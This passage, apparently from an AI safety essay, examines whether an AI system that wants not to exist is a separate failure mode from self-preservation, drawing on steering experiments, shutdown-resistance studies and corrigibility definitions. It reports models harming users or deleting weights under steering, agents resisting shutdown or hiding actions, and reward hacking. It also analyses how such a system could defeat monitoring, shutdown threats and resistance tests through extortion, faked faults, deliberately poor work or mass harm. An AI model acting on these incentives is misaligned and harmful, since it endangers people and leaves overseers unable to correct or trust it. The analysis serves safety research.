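| Situation | A model that accepts ending | An existence-averse model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells it to shut down | Complies | Complies |
| It could shut itself down, but nobody has asked it to | Carries on | Shuts itself down |
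| Its developer promises to keep its weights | Doesn't mind | May object, since someone could run it again |
| A low test score would lead to its deletion | Answers as well as it can | Has a reason to fail |

The nearest thing to a test of the second row is *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026), a study of pain that repeatedly made a version of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, choose between two buttons. One button would permanently delete every copy of the model's weights, and the other flipped a switch that did nothing. With no interference from the researchers, the model chose deletion 5% of the time. When the alternative was turning on a desk lamp, it chose deletion 1.5% of the time. Given a choice between ending the conversation and continuing it, the model ended it in 0.5% of trials.

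This is some evidence that the model had no wish to end. But the test covered only one model, which has 32 billion parameters and is much less capable than the leading systems of late 2026, and it gave the model little reason to believe that the button was real. The 5% figure is slightly odd because the same model never deleted the user's photos or another model's weights when the alternative was the inert switch. It may care a little less about its own weights than about other people's property, but that is far from wanting its weights deleted.

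Ending a conversation is an even weaker sign that a model does not want to exist, since the model may still be running in many others. Tagliabue and colleagues cite several studies in which models robustly preferred some conversations to others. A model that leaves an abusive user could simply prefer a better conversation.

### Models that call themselves failures

Models sometimes express something close to a wish to stop. In the summer of 2025, users of Google's Gemini posted exchanges in which the model repeatedly failed to fix some code and then called itself a failure and a disgrace, in some cases dozens of times in a row. Sometimes it also said it was quitting. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google DeepMind, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix.

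A loop would explain the repetition. A language model predicts what comes next from the text so far, so several lines of self-abuse make another more likely. A loop doesn't explain why Gemini started to insult itself. One plausible reason is that people write this way when their code keeps failing, and Gemini was trained on a great deal of human writing. Whatever the cause, if Gemini wanted anything, it wanted to give up on a task it was failing. That is closer to the behavior of the game-playing agents that died to avoid losing than to a dislike of being run.

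Researchers can produce similar language deliberately through a technique called steering. A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and activations lie further along that direction when the text involves the concept. To steer the model, researchers add the direction to its activations while it writes.

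Tagliabue and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to pain. They wrote 200 sentences, half of which described physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain (an example of cognitive pain is repeatedly failing at a problem). The other half were controls, which were either neutral or shared one feature with pain, such as fear, anger, bad events or a painless bodily sensation. They averaged the activations for each half, subtracted one average from the other, and removed the main ways the control sentences differed from each other.

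They did this in 25 open-weight models from five families. For a random pain sentence and a random control sentence, the pain sentence lies further along the direction 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. Sentences about painless injuries scored below pain sentences in every model, though above the other controls, so the direction may partly track injury.

"Pain" is a reasonable label for the direction but not a precise one, because the direction also overlaps with other bad feelings. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, its similarity to the direction for negative emotion is 0.77 when both are measured from a common neutral starting point. The similarity is only 0.21 for the direction as the researchers built it, but their method had subtracted much of what the two share.

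When Tagliabue and colleagues added the direction to the models' activations with increasing strength, the models first expressed mild distress, then declared themselves worthless, and finally produced repetition or nonsense. The prompts were about things as dull as possible, such as putting an object in a drawer. One completion read "this is a painful experience. I want to stop".

That completion is unusual. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), a follow-up experiment, found no words for physical pain in any of 160 completions. Words of self-condemnation, such as "guilty" and "worthless", appeared in none of the 10 completions without steering, and in 3, 9 and then all 10 as steering along the pain direction grew stronger. They increased more slowly with steering towards sadness, and steering towards fear or in random directions had almost no effect. Some of the words came from lists of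 possible answers that the model wrote itself, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", so they weren't always reports of how the model felt.

### Whether a bad state makes a model harm people

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested how steered models behave. They first trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 not to answer every question about their own state with a denial. Each model had to choose between two buttons while talking to a user. In the trials most relevant to the worry about aversion, one button would relieve the model's pain but hurt someone, and the other flipped a switch that did nothing.

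Without steering, the two larger models chose relief that harmed someone else in at most 4% of trials. With the pain direction active, the 32-billion-parameter model did so in 25% to 55% of trials, depending on the harm, and the 72-billion-parameter model in 56% to 71%. The harms included deleting the user's files, giving the user a painful zap and deleting every copy of another model. The news story mentioned earlier about a "pain" signal was based on this experiment.

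The obvious interpretation is that the models were suffering and would hurt someone to make it stop. Later versions of the paper include controls that make this very unlikely. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model, with a random direction of the same strength for comparison:

| What the model chose | No steering | Random direction | Pain direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relief, at no cost to anyone, over an inert switch | 86% | 81% | 56% |
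| Relief that also deletes the user's photos, over an inert switch | 0% | 15% | 55% |
| Deleting the user's photos, with no relief, over an inert switch | 0% | 13% | 75% |
| Deleting the user's photos over deleting the user's spam | 0% | 19% | 94% |
| Deleting its own weights over an inert switch | 5% | 21% | 75% |
| Deleting its own weights over turning on a lamp | 1.5% | 15% | 88% |
| Ending the conversation over continuing it | 0.5% | 0% | 4% |

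A model trying to escape pain would press a free relief button more often when in pain, but the steered model pressed it less often. Such a model would also be more likely to delete the photos if doing so brought relief, but the steered model was less likely to. The steered model seems to have been drawn to the destructive option, whatever it was.

It wasn't clear that the model preferred destruction. The researchers asked it which button would be better to press and which would be worse. Without steering, it always called the harmless button better and the harmful one worse. When steered with the pain direction, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. It still answered general knowledge questions as accurately as before and got 99.6% of simple two-option questions right, so general confusion alone doesn't explain the contradictory answers.

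Random interference doesn't explain the results either. Tagliabue and colleagues tried 100 more random directions on four of the choices, and at most 5 of those directions matched the pain direction on any one choice. Steering towards fear had a much weaker effect than steering towards pain. Steering towards sadness had a strong effect when the other button did nothing, but a much smaller one when it did something harmless. Under sadness, the button that deleted the photos was chosen over the one that turned on the lamp only 10% of the time, compared with 83% under pain.

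Two results in the table weigh against interpreting the self-deletions as a wish to die, although they look like the strongest evidence for one. When the alternative was an inert switch, the steered model deleted its own weights exactly as often as it deleted the user's photos. It also almost always stayed when it could end the conversation without destroying anything, whereas a system that wanted to be off would be expected to leave more often.

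Tagliabue and colleagues suggest the direction may correspond to a passive kind of pain. Animals that can't escape repeated shocks sometimes stop trying, even after they are given a way out. The researchers also allow that steering may just overload the model's decision-making. Either way, an artificially induced state weakened the models' usual avoidance of harm without giving them a goal that the harm would serve.

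It is much less clear how often this happens without steering. The researchers gave the model 140 saved conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or gaslit it. The pain direction became active in conversations like these, but in 560 trials the model never chose the button whose only effect was harm. More worryingly, *Model Welfare*, a summary of the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, reports that representations of negative emotion preceded some cases of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing its task. This happened without steering, but the order of events doesn't establish that the negative state caused the cheating.

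### Escaping a state and escaping existence

Some models try to escape bad states. Tagliabue and colleagues summarise a 2026 paper in which Berg and Kaiser gave models a tool that removed an artificially induced negative state. The models used the tool and avoided options that the researchers had paired with the state. Tagliabue and colleagues ran the same procedure on another open-weight model, OLMo-2. It reset itself on 2% to 5% of turns under the pain direction and 7% to 9% under a random one. In separate runs with a more general negative direction, it reset itself on 21% to 35% of turns. The runs aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that only some unpleasant states motivate a model to act.

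A model that resets itself does so to end a bad state, and it keeps running afterwards. Suppose a model assigns a value of 1 to an ordinary hour of running, −3 to an hour in the bad state, and 0 to being off. If it has a reset tool, it uses the tool and returns to ordinary running. If its only way out is an off-button, it presses the button, because 0 is better than −3. In that case, shutdown is a means of escaping the bad state, and the model would rank being restarted in an ordinary state above staying off.

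An existence-averse model would press the off-button even if it could use the reset tool instead, because it is averse to running even in ordinary conditions. Offering a model both options would therefore be a good test of whether it wants to stop existing or only to escape a particular state. The result would also help operators decide how to respond. If the model wants only to escape a state, they can remove that state and keep the model, and they don't need to promise that nobody will ever run it again.

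The pain experiments are poor evidence for most of the dangers described earlier, because the steered models weren't pursuing relief. Those dangers involve a system that pursues shutdown by whatever means work, such as threatening its operators or attacking people who could restart it. The steered models' behaviour suggests a different danger for designs that deliberately make running unpleasant, like the Meeseeks system. If the unpleasantness were similar to the pain direction, it might make the system less restrained about harming people, even when harming them wouldn't bring shutdown closer. It is an open question whether a penalty for running would produce anything like that state.

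Models' own representations of shutdown suggest the opposite. Tagliabue and colleagues measured how 25 models represented 420 short conversations, including some in which the user threatened to shut the model down. On a scale where 0 is the average conversation, these threats scored +0.70 for fear and only +0.23 for pain. That much fear would be surprising in a model that wanted to be shut down, although it could reflect what the model associates with such threats in general rather than its own attitude.

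### Role-play, prompts and human writing

All of these results have explanations that don't require a model to want to exist or not to exist. The most general is role-play. Language models can write as almost any character, and a model in a story about an AI facing deletion may act as such an AI would in fiction. Tagliabue and colleagues accept that steering may cause a model to play a character in pain. In some of Zhang and colleagues' episodes, Qwen3.8-27B repeatedly referred to its assigned goal and planned to hide its actions. They think this behavior may reflect how the model interpreted its role.

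Role-play is hard to rule out. Zhang and colleagues saved the reasoning of three models. Two of the models called almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation reduced the rate only from 68% to 60%. This counts against the idea that agents misbehave mainly because they recognise a test, but a model that recognises a test can still play the part it thinks the test calls for.

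Prompts also strongly affect the results. The models Palisade tested resisted shutdown more or less often depending on the wording and placement of the instruction to allow it. Zhang and colleagues deliberately heightened every pressure towards self-preservation in their base scenarios, so 26.4% isn't an estimate of how often deployed agents behave this way. Someone could presumably write scenarios that push just as hard in the other direction, with an exhausted agent, a pointless task and an easy exit, and find models that seem to want to die.

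Training can change what a model reports even more easily. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen denied having feelings in 8 out of 8 answers about its state before the researchers' extra training, and in 0 out of 8 afterwards. A standard denial could hide a wish to continue or to stop, if the model had one, but training that removes the denial could also teach the model to claim states it doesn't have.

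Human writing is probably the source of much of this behaviour. The pain direction was already present in base models, which are trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. People mostly write about death as something to avoid, so a model trained on their writing will usually sound self-preserving. People also write about wanting everything to stop, generally after failure or humiliation. If models learn both patterns, they should express despair in roughly the same circumstances as people do, and Gemini's outbursts fit this well.

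Copying can't fully explain the pain direction, though. Human writing is full of bodily pain, yet steered models hardly ever mentioned bodies. Tagliabue and colleagues also tried to build the direction from simple statistics about which words occur together. This version separated painful sentences from the controls, but it didn't reproduce the contrast between harm aimed at the model and suffering described by a user. The models apparently learned something more specific about whose pain it was, even if they learned it from human writing.

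None of these explanations makes the behaviour safe. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent playing a character with a survival instinct can do real harm once it has tools, and so can an agent playing one that despairs. The explanations matter more for how long the behaviour would last. A role or mood that comes from the conversation should end with it, so it is unlikely to support months of planning against a restart. Agents that keep notes between runs could be an exception, because an agent that writes that it is worthless and wants to stop will read that again the next time someone starts it.

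## Whether this is a separate failure mode

Engineers treat rust and overloading as separate ways for a bridge to fail, even though the bridge collapses in both cases, because paint prevents one and a weight limit prevents the other. The same standard works for AI systems. A system that does not want to exist fails in its own way if at least one of these is true:

- its dangerous behaviour has a different cause;
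- it harms different people, or harms them by different acts;
- it gets past safeguards that would stop a self-preserving system.

A difference in cause is, by itself, weak evidence of a separate failure mode. A system that wants staples and a system that wants paperclips have different goals, but nobody needs separate precautions against them. The most important question is whether the safeguards developers have prepared for self-preserving systems would also work on systems that do not want to exist.

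### The same danger from another goal

Bostrom argued that survival is only one of several useful means to a goal. Staying off for good is also a goal about the future, and a more powerful system can do more to achieve it, such as finding more of its backups. Conitzer notes that a system that seeks shutdown may gather power while it can't shut itself down, possibly in order to become able to.

Even a system that does not want to exist can try to stay on as a means of preventing later runs. Suppose it is ten days into a 30-day plan to prevent its own restart when its operators try to switch it off. If it accepts, it expects to lose 1,000 from later runs. If it stays on for the remaining 20 days and the plan works half the time, it expects to lose 520, made up of 20 for those days and 500 from later runs. Like the coffee robot, it therefore resists its operators because it hasn't finished.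 It would accept shutdown only if it expected to lose less than 40 from later runs.

Thornley's First Theorem also covers both kinds of system under the same assumptions. Some remedies apply to both as well. A system that cares enough about people won't hurt them to stay on or to stay off, and one that strongly dislikes tampering with its shutdown button won't do it to prevent a shutdown or to cause one.

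This is a good argument that the harmful acts are familiar. It is much less convincing about safeguards, because several of them work only on a system that minds being shut down.

### When shutdown is no punishment

Operators can discourage a self-preserving system from breaking a rule by threatening to shut it down. Suppose such a system values the rest of its run at 100 and gains 20 by breaking the rule. An existence-averse system counts the rest of its run as −100, and breaking the rule costs it 20 in time and effort. If operators notice, they shut the system down. Each system's overall gain from breaking the rule is then:

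| Chance that operators notice | Self-preserving system | Existence-averse system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +10 | −10 |
| 50% | −30 | +30 |
| 90% | −70 | +70 |

Better monitoring makes the self-preserving system behave and the existence-averse system misbehave. Both change their behaviour when the chance passes 20%.

Operators could instead threaten the existence-averse system with a longer run, but a self-preserving system would welcome that, so operators would need to know which kind they had. The slow shutdown that Goldstein and Robinson suggest might deter both, since the self-preserving system would lose most of its freedom of action and the existence-averse system would have to keep running.

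Pressing the off-switch still stops either system. But if a system wants to be off, shutting it down may reward whatever led the operators to do so, which also gives the system a reason to use extortion. A system that has shut down can't learn from this reward, but others can. If a record of the incident ends up in the next version's training data, or in notes that other instances read, those systems will see that misbehaviour led to shutdown. A self-preserving system would take the same record as a warning.

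Conitzer points out that relying on people to switch off dangerous AI requires them to judge correctly when to do it, and to do it even if the system is still useful. A self-preserving system can make both harder by hiding its faults and making itself difficult to replace. An existence-averse system has the opposite incentives, to exaggerate its faults and make itself useless. Operators would therefore have to doubt a system's reports of its own faults as well as its favorable reports about itself.

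### Tests and rules that look for resistance

Tests for shutdown resistance usually can't detect a system that wants to stop. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation as acting to prevent, delay or reverse one's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining. Some of their scenarios ask an agent to report its own fault or to advise on whether people should keep it. An agent that invented a fault or unfairly recommended its own removal would not count as self-preserving under this definition.

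They also don't count an agent that refuses to take part at all or does poor work throughout the task. That makes sense for a test of self-preservation, since neither behaviour necessarily helps an agent survive, but both are among the simplest ways for an existence-averse system to convince people that it isn't worth running.

Thorstad reports a similarly ambiguous result. DeepMind's interpretability team followed up Palisade's shutdown experiments and eliminated resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to shut themselves down. Telling them that they were about to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system also eliminated it. This is good evidence that clear instructions reduce resistance, but both an obedient model and one that welcomed deletion would have behaved this way.

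A shutdown test would miss a system that does not want to exist if the system had nothing left to do to prevent its restart. A system that still had steps to take would resist shutdown, so a test that gave it a chance to take them could catch it.

Whether such a system counts as a failure depends on whose definition developers use. A competent system that frightened its operators into switching it off could meet Thorstad's conditions, which don't forbid causing a shutdown, but would fail Thornley's.

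Soares and colleagues' broader idea of a corrigible system, which Thorstad summarises, would also exclude an existence-averse system that manipulates or deceives its programmers. A corrigible system also tends to repair broken safety measures, as an existence-averse system would if its shutdown button broke.

None of these definitions explicitly requires a system to leave people able to run it again. Corrigibility arguably implies this requirement, because a corrigible system must preserve its programmers' ability to correct it, and nobody can correct a system that has wiped its own weights. Yudkowsky's demand for safe suspension to disk covers the requirement more directly.

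Company rules can have the same gap. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the draft code of conduct that Microsoft published for its own models on 14 September 2026. Under the draft, models may not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people, and any sub-agents they use must also honour shutdown instructions. A system that does not want to exist could obey the shutdown rules without giving up anything it wanted.

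The draft's other rules would constrain it more. They forbid models to deceive people to evade oversight, conceal their actions, assist cyberattacks or mass harm, or expand their goals on their own. A system that followed these rules couldn't fake a hardware fault or hack a power company to get itself switched off. Deleting its own weights would probably also exceed the bounds its operators had set. If training makes models follow the code, the code as a whole therefore covers much more of the danger than its shutdown rule does. But Gibson lists no rule specifically against seeking shutdown or preventing a restart, and a specific rule would be easier to test.

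### A system that doesn't need people

AI Impacts, a research organisation, argues that if an AI killed everyone on Earth at once, it would probably be committing suicide. Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. Their processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them depends on one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies can do each step, and much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads.

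An AI that wanted to survive would therefore have to learn to do all this work first. It would also have to practise, since otherwise its survival would depend on skills it had never tried. AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI manufacturing chips or maintaining its own power grid much more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the people with the right skills, but they are spread across the world, and it would need all of them to cooperate.

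One reader objected that AI Impacts overstates the obstacles because it doesn't consider how an AI determined to overcome them would do it. That seems fair, and the protection these obstacles provide will weaken as machines take over more of the work. But while it lasts, it gives people time and some warning.

AI Impacts assumes that an AI with long-term goals needs to survive to achieve them. But staying off for good is a long-term goal that doesn't require survival. If a system wanted no copy of itself ever to run again, it would benefit if the power grid collapsed after everyone died. It would need to be able to kill people, but not to do their work afterwards.

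Suppose AI becomes able to kill everyone in five years but can't maintain its own hardware for another ten. A self-preserving system would have a strong reason to wait those ten years, which an existence-averse system would lack. AI's dependence on people is the clearest case of a safeguard that works against one and fails against the other, and the one whose failure could kill the most people. AI Impacts acknowledges a similar risk, noting that people sometimes commit murder-suicide and that the possibility deserves attention in AI too, even if killing for power seems the bigger problem.

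### Milder, rarer or both

Not wanting to exist could be a separate failure mode and still deserve less worry than self-preservation. A self-preserving system can come into conflict with people for as long as it runs, whereas an existence-averse system's conflict with them may end once it is shut down. If a self-preserving system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance over 20 years is about 64%. An existence-averse system might have a one-time 20% chance of causing one while getting itself shut down.

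The advantage of a short conflict disappears if people keep turning the system back on. Five shutdowns, each with a 20% chance of catastrophe, carry a 67% chance of at least one catastrophe. The danger can also outlast the system if it leaves something behind to prevent a restart. A short conflict is no safer if the system ends itself in a way that kills everyone.

There are better reasons to expect such systems to be rare. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and others that, for agents maximising their average reward over time, avoiding permanent shutdown is best under most reward functions. Like Krakovna and Kramár's theorem, the proof counts possible reward functions but doesn't establish which ones training tends to produce.

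Conitzer mentions an experiment in which agents did learn to avoid dying, though nobody had rewarded them for surviving. Researchers rewarded them for curiosity, and they avoided death in games even when it only sent them back to the beginning, because the beginning had become too familiar to earn them much reward.

Selection could make aversion to existing even rarer, since variants that don't want to end keep running. People would add to this pressure by trying to remove anything that made their systems quit. Suppose half of a company's models want to end, and each of these does half as much work as an ordinary model before it quits. If the company expands its use of each kind in proportion to the work that kind does, the ratio of averse to ordinary models halves every round. After ten rounds, only about one model in a thousand wants to end.

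But selection removes only the systems that manage to shut themselves down. If 80 out of 100 existence-averse systems can reach an off-button, those 80 shut down without causing harm. The other 20 have to earn their shutdown, manipulate someone or break something, so selection leaves behind the systems with the most reason to cause harm. If they work hard for a promised shutdown, the company may prefer them to ordinary models. Selection also tends to remove the wish to end from systems whose designers put it there as a tripwire.

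New models could also acquire the aversion, for example from the human writing they learn from. Selection still makes a large population of existence-averse systems unlikely, but it offers less protection against a single very capable one, which could do irreversible damage before selection had any effect.

### How much the system wants to end

The strongest arguments on each side apply to different systems. A system that objects only to its current run gets everything it wants from shutdown, so threatening to switch it off is useless, and it will usually pass a test of whether it resists shutdown. But it has no reason to prevent a restart, and it doesn't care whether people survive after it is off. It is a separate failure mode if failure modes are distinguished by which safeguards work against them, but it has most reason to harm the people keeping it on, and the danger from that run usually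 ends when it is shut down.

A system that wants its own line of memory to end for good may also threaten people who could restore its files, though deleting those files might satisfy it.

A system that objects to any copy of its weights running behaves much more like a self-preserving one. Suppose 1,000 copies are running, and it counts each day that a copy runs as a loss of 1. Shutting itself down would prevent a loss of 1 per day, but a 1% chance of ending all 1,000 copies would prevent an expected loss of 10 per day, so it stays on to try. It will resist shutdown unless it expects another copy to carry on the plan, and operators can deter it by threatening to switch it off before it finishes. It also has reason to gather power in the usual ways. Unlike a self-preserving system, it doesn't need people to keep its hardware working after it has ended them all.

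A wider aversion therefore makes the system more dangerous but most of its behaviour more familiar. Whether the system wants to stay off permanently matters for the same reason. A system that wants all its copies off only for a moment may cause a huge outage, but it has no reason to kill everyone who could restart them.

Conitzer distinguishes controlling what an AI wants from limiting what it can do. Limits on its abilities, such as keeping it away from power grids and weapons, can protect people from every system in the table below, so the last column lists only safeguards that depend on what the system wants.

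| System | What it wants | Whom it has reason to harm | When the danger ends | Safeguards that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preserving | To keep running, usually to pursue another goal | People who could stop it or who control resources it needs | When neither it nor a working copy is running | Threats of shutdown, tests for resistance, its need for people |
| Averse to this run | An early end to the run | Operators who keep it on | At shutdown | An easy, harmless exit |
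| Averse to this instance ever running again | A permanent end to its own line of memory | Its operators and anyone who could restore its files | When nobody can or will restore them, unless it leaves a guard | Deleting the files, or a promise it believes |
| Averse to any run of its weights | A permanent end to every copy | Anyone who could run a copy | When no copy can run again, unless it leaves a guard | Threats to stop it before it finishes, some tests for resistance |

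A system may also move down the table. If it learned in training to end only its current run, it might start to object to later runs too after people had restarted it a few times. It would then begin to resist shutdown without liking its existence any better. Operators might conclude that it had become self-preserving and promise to keep its weights safe, which would give it another reason to act against the operators.
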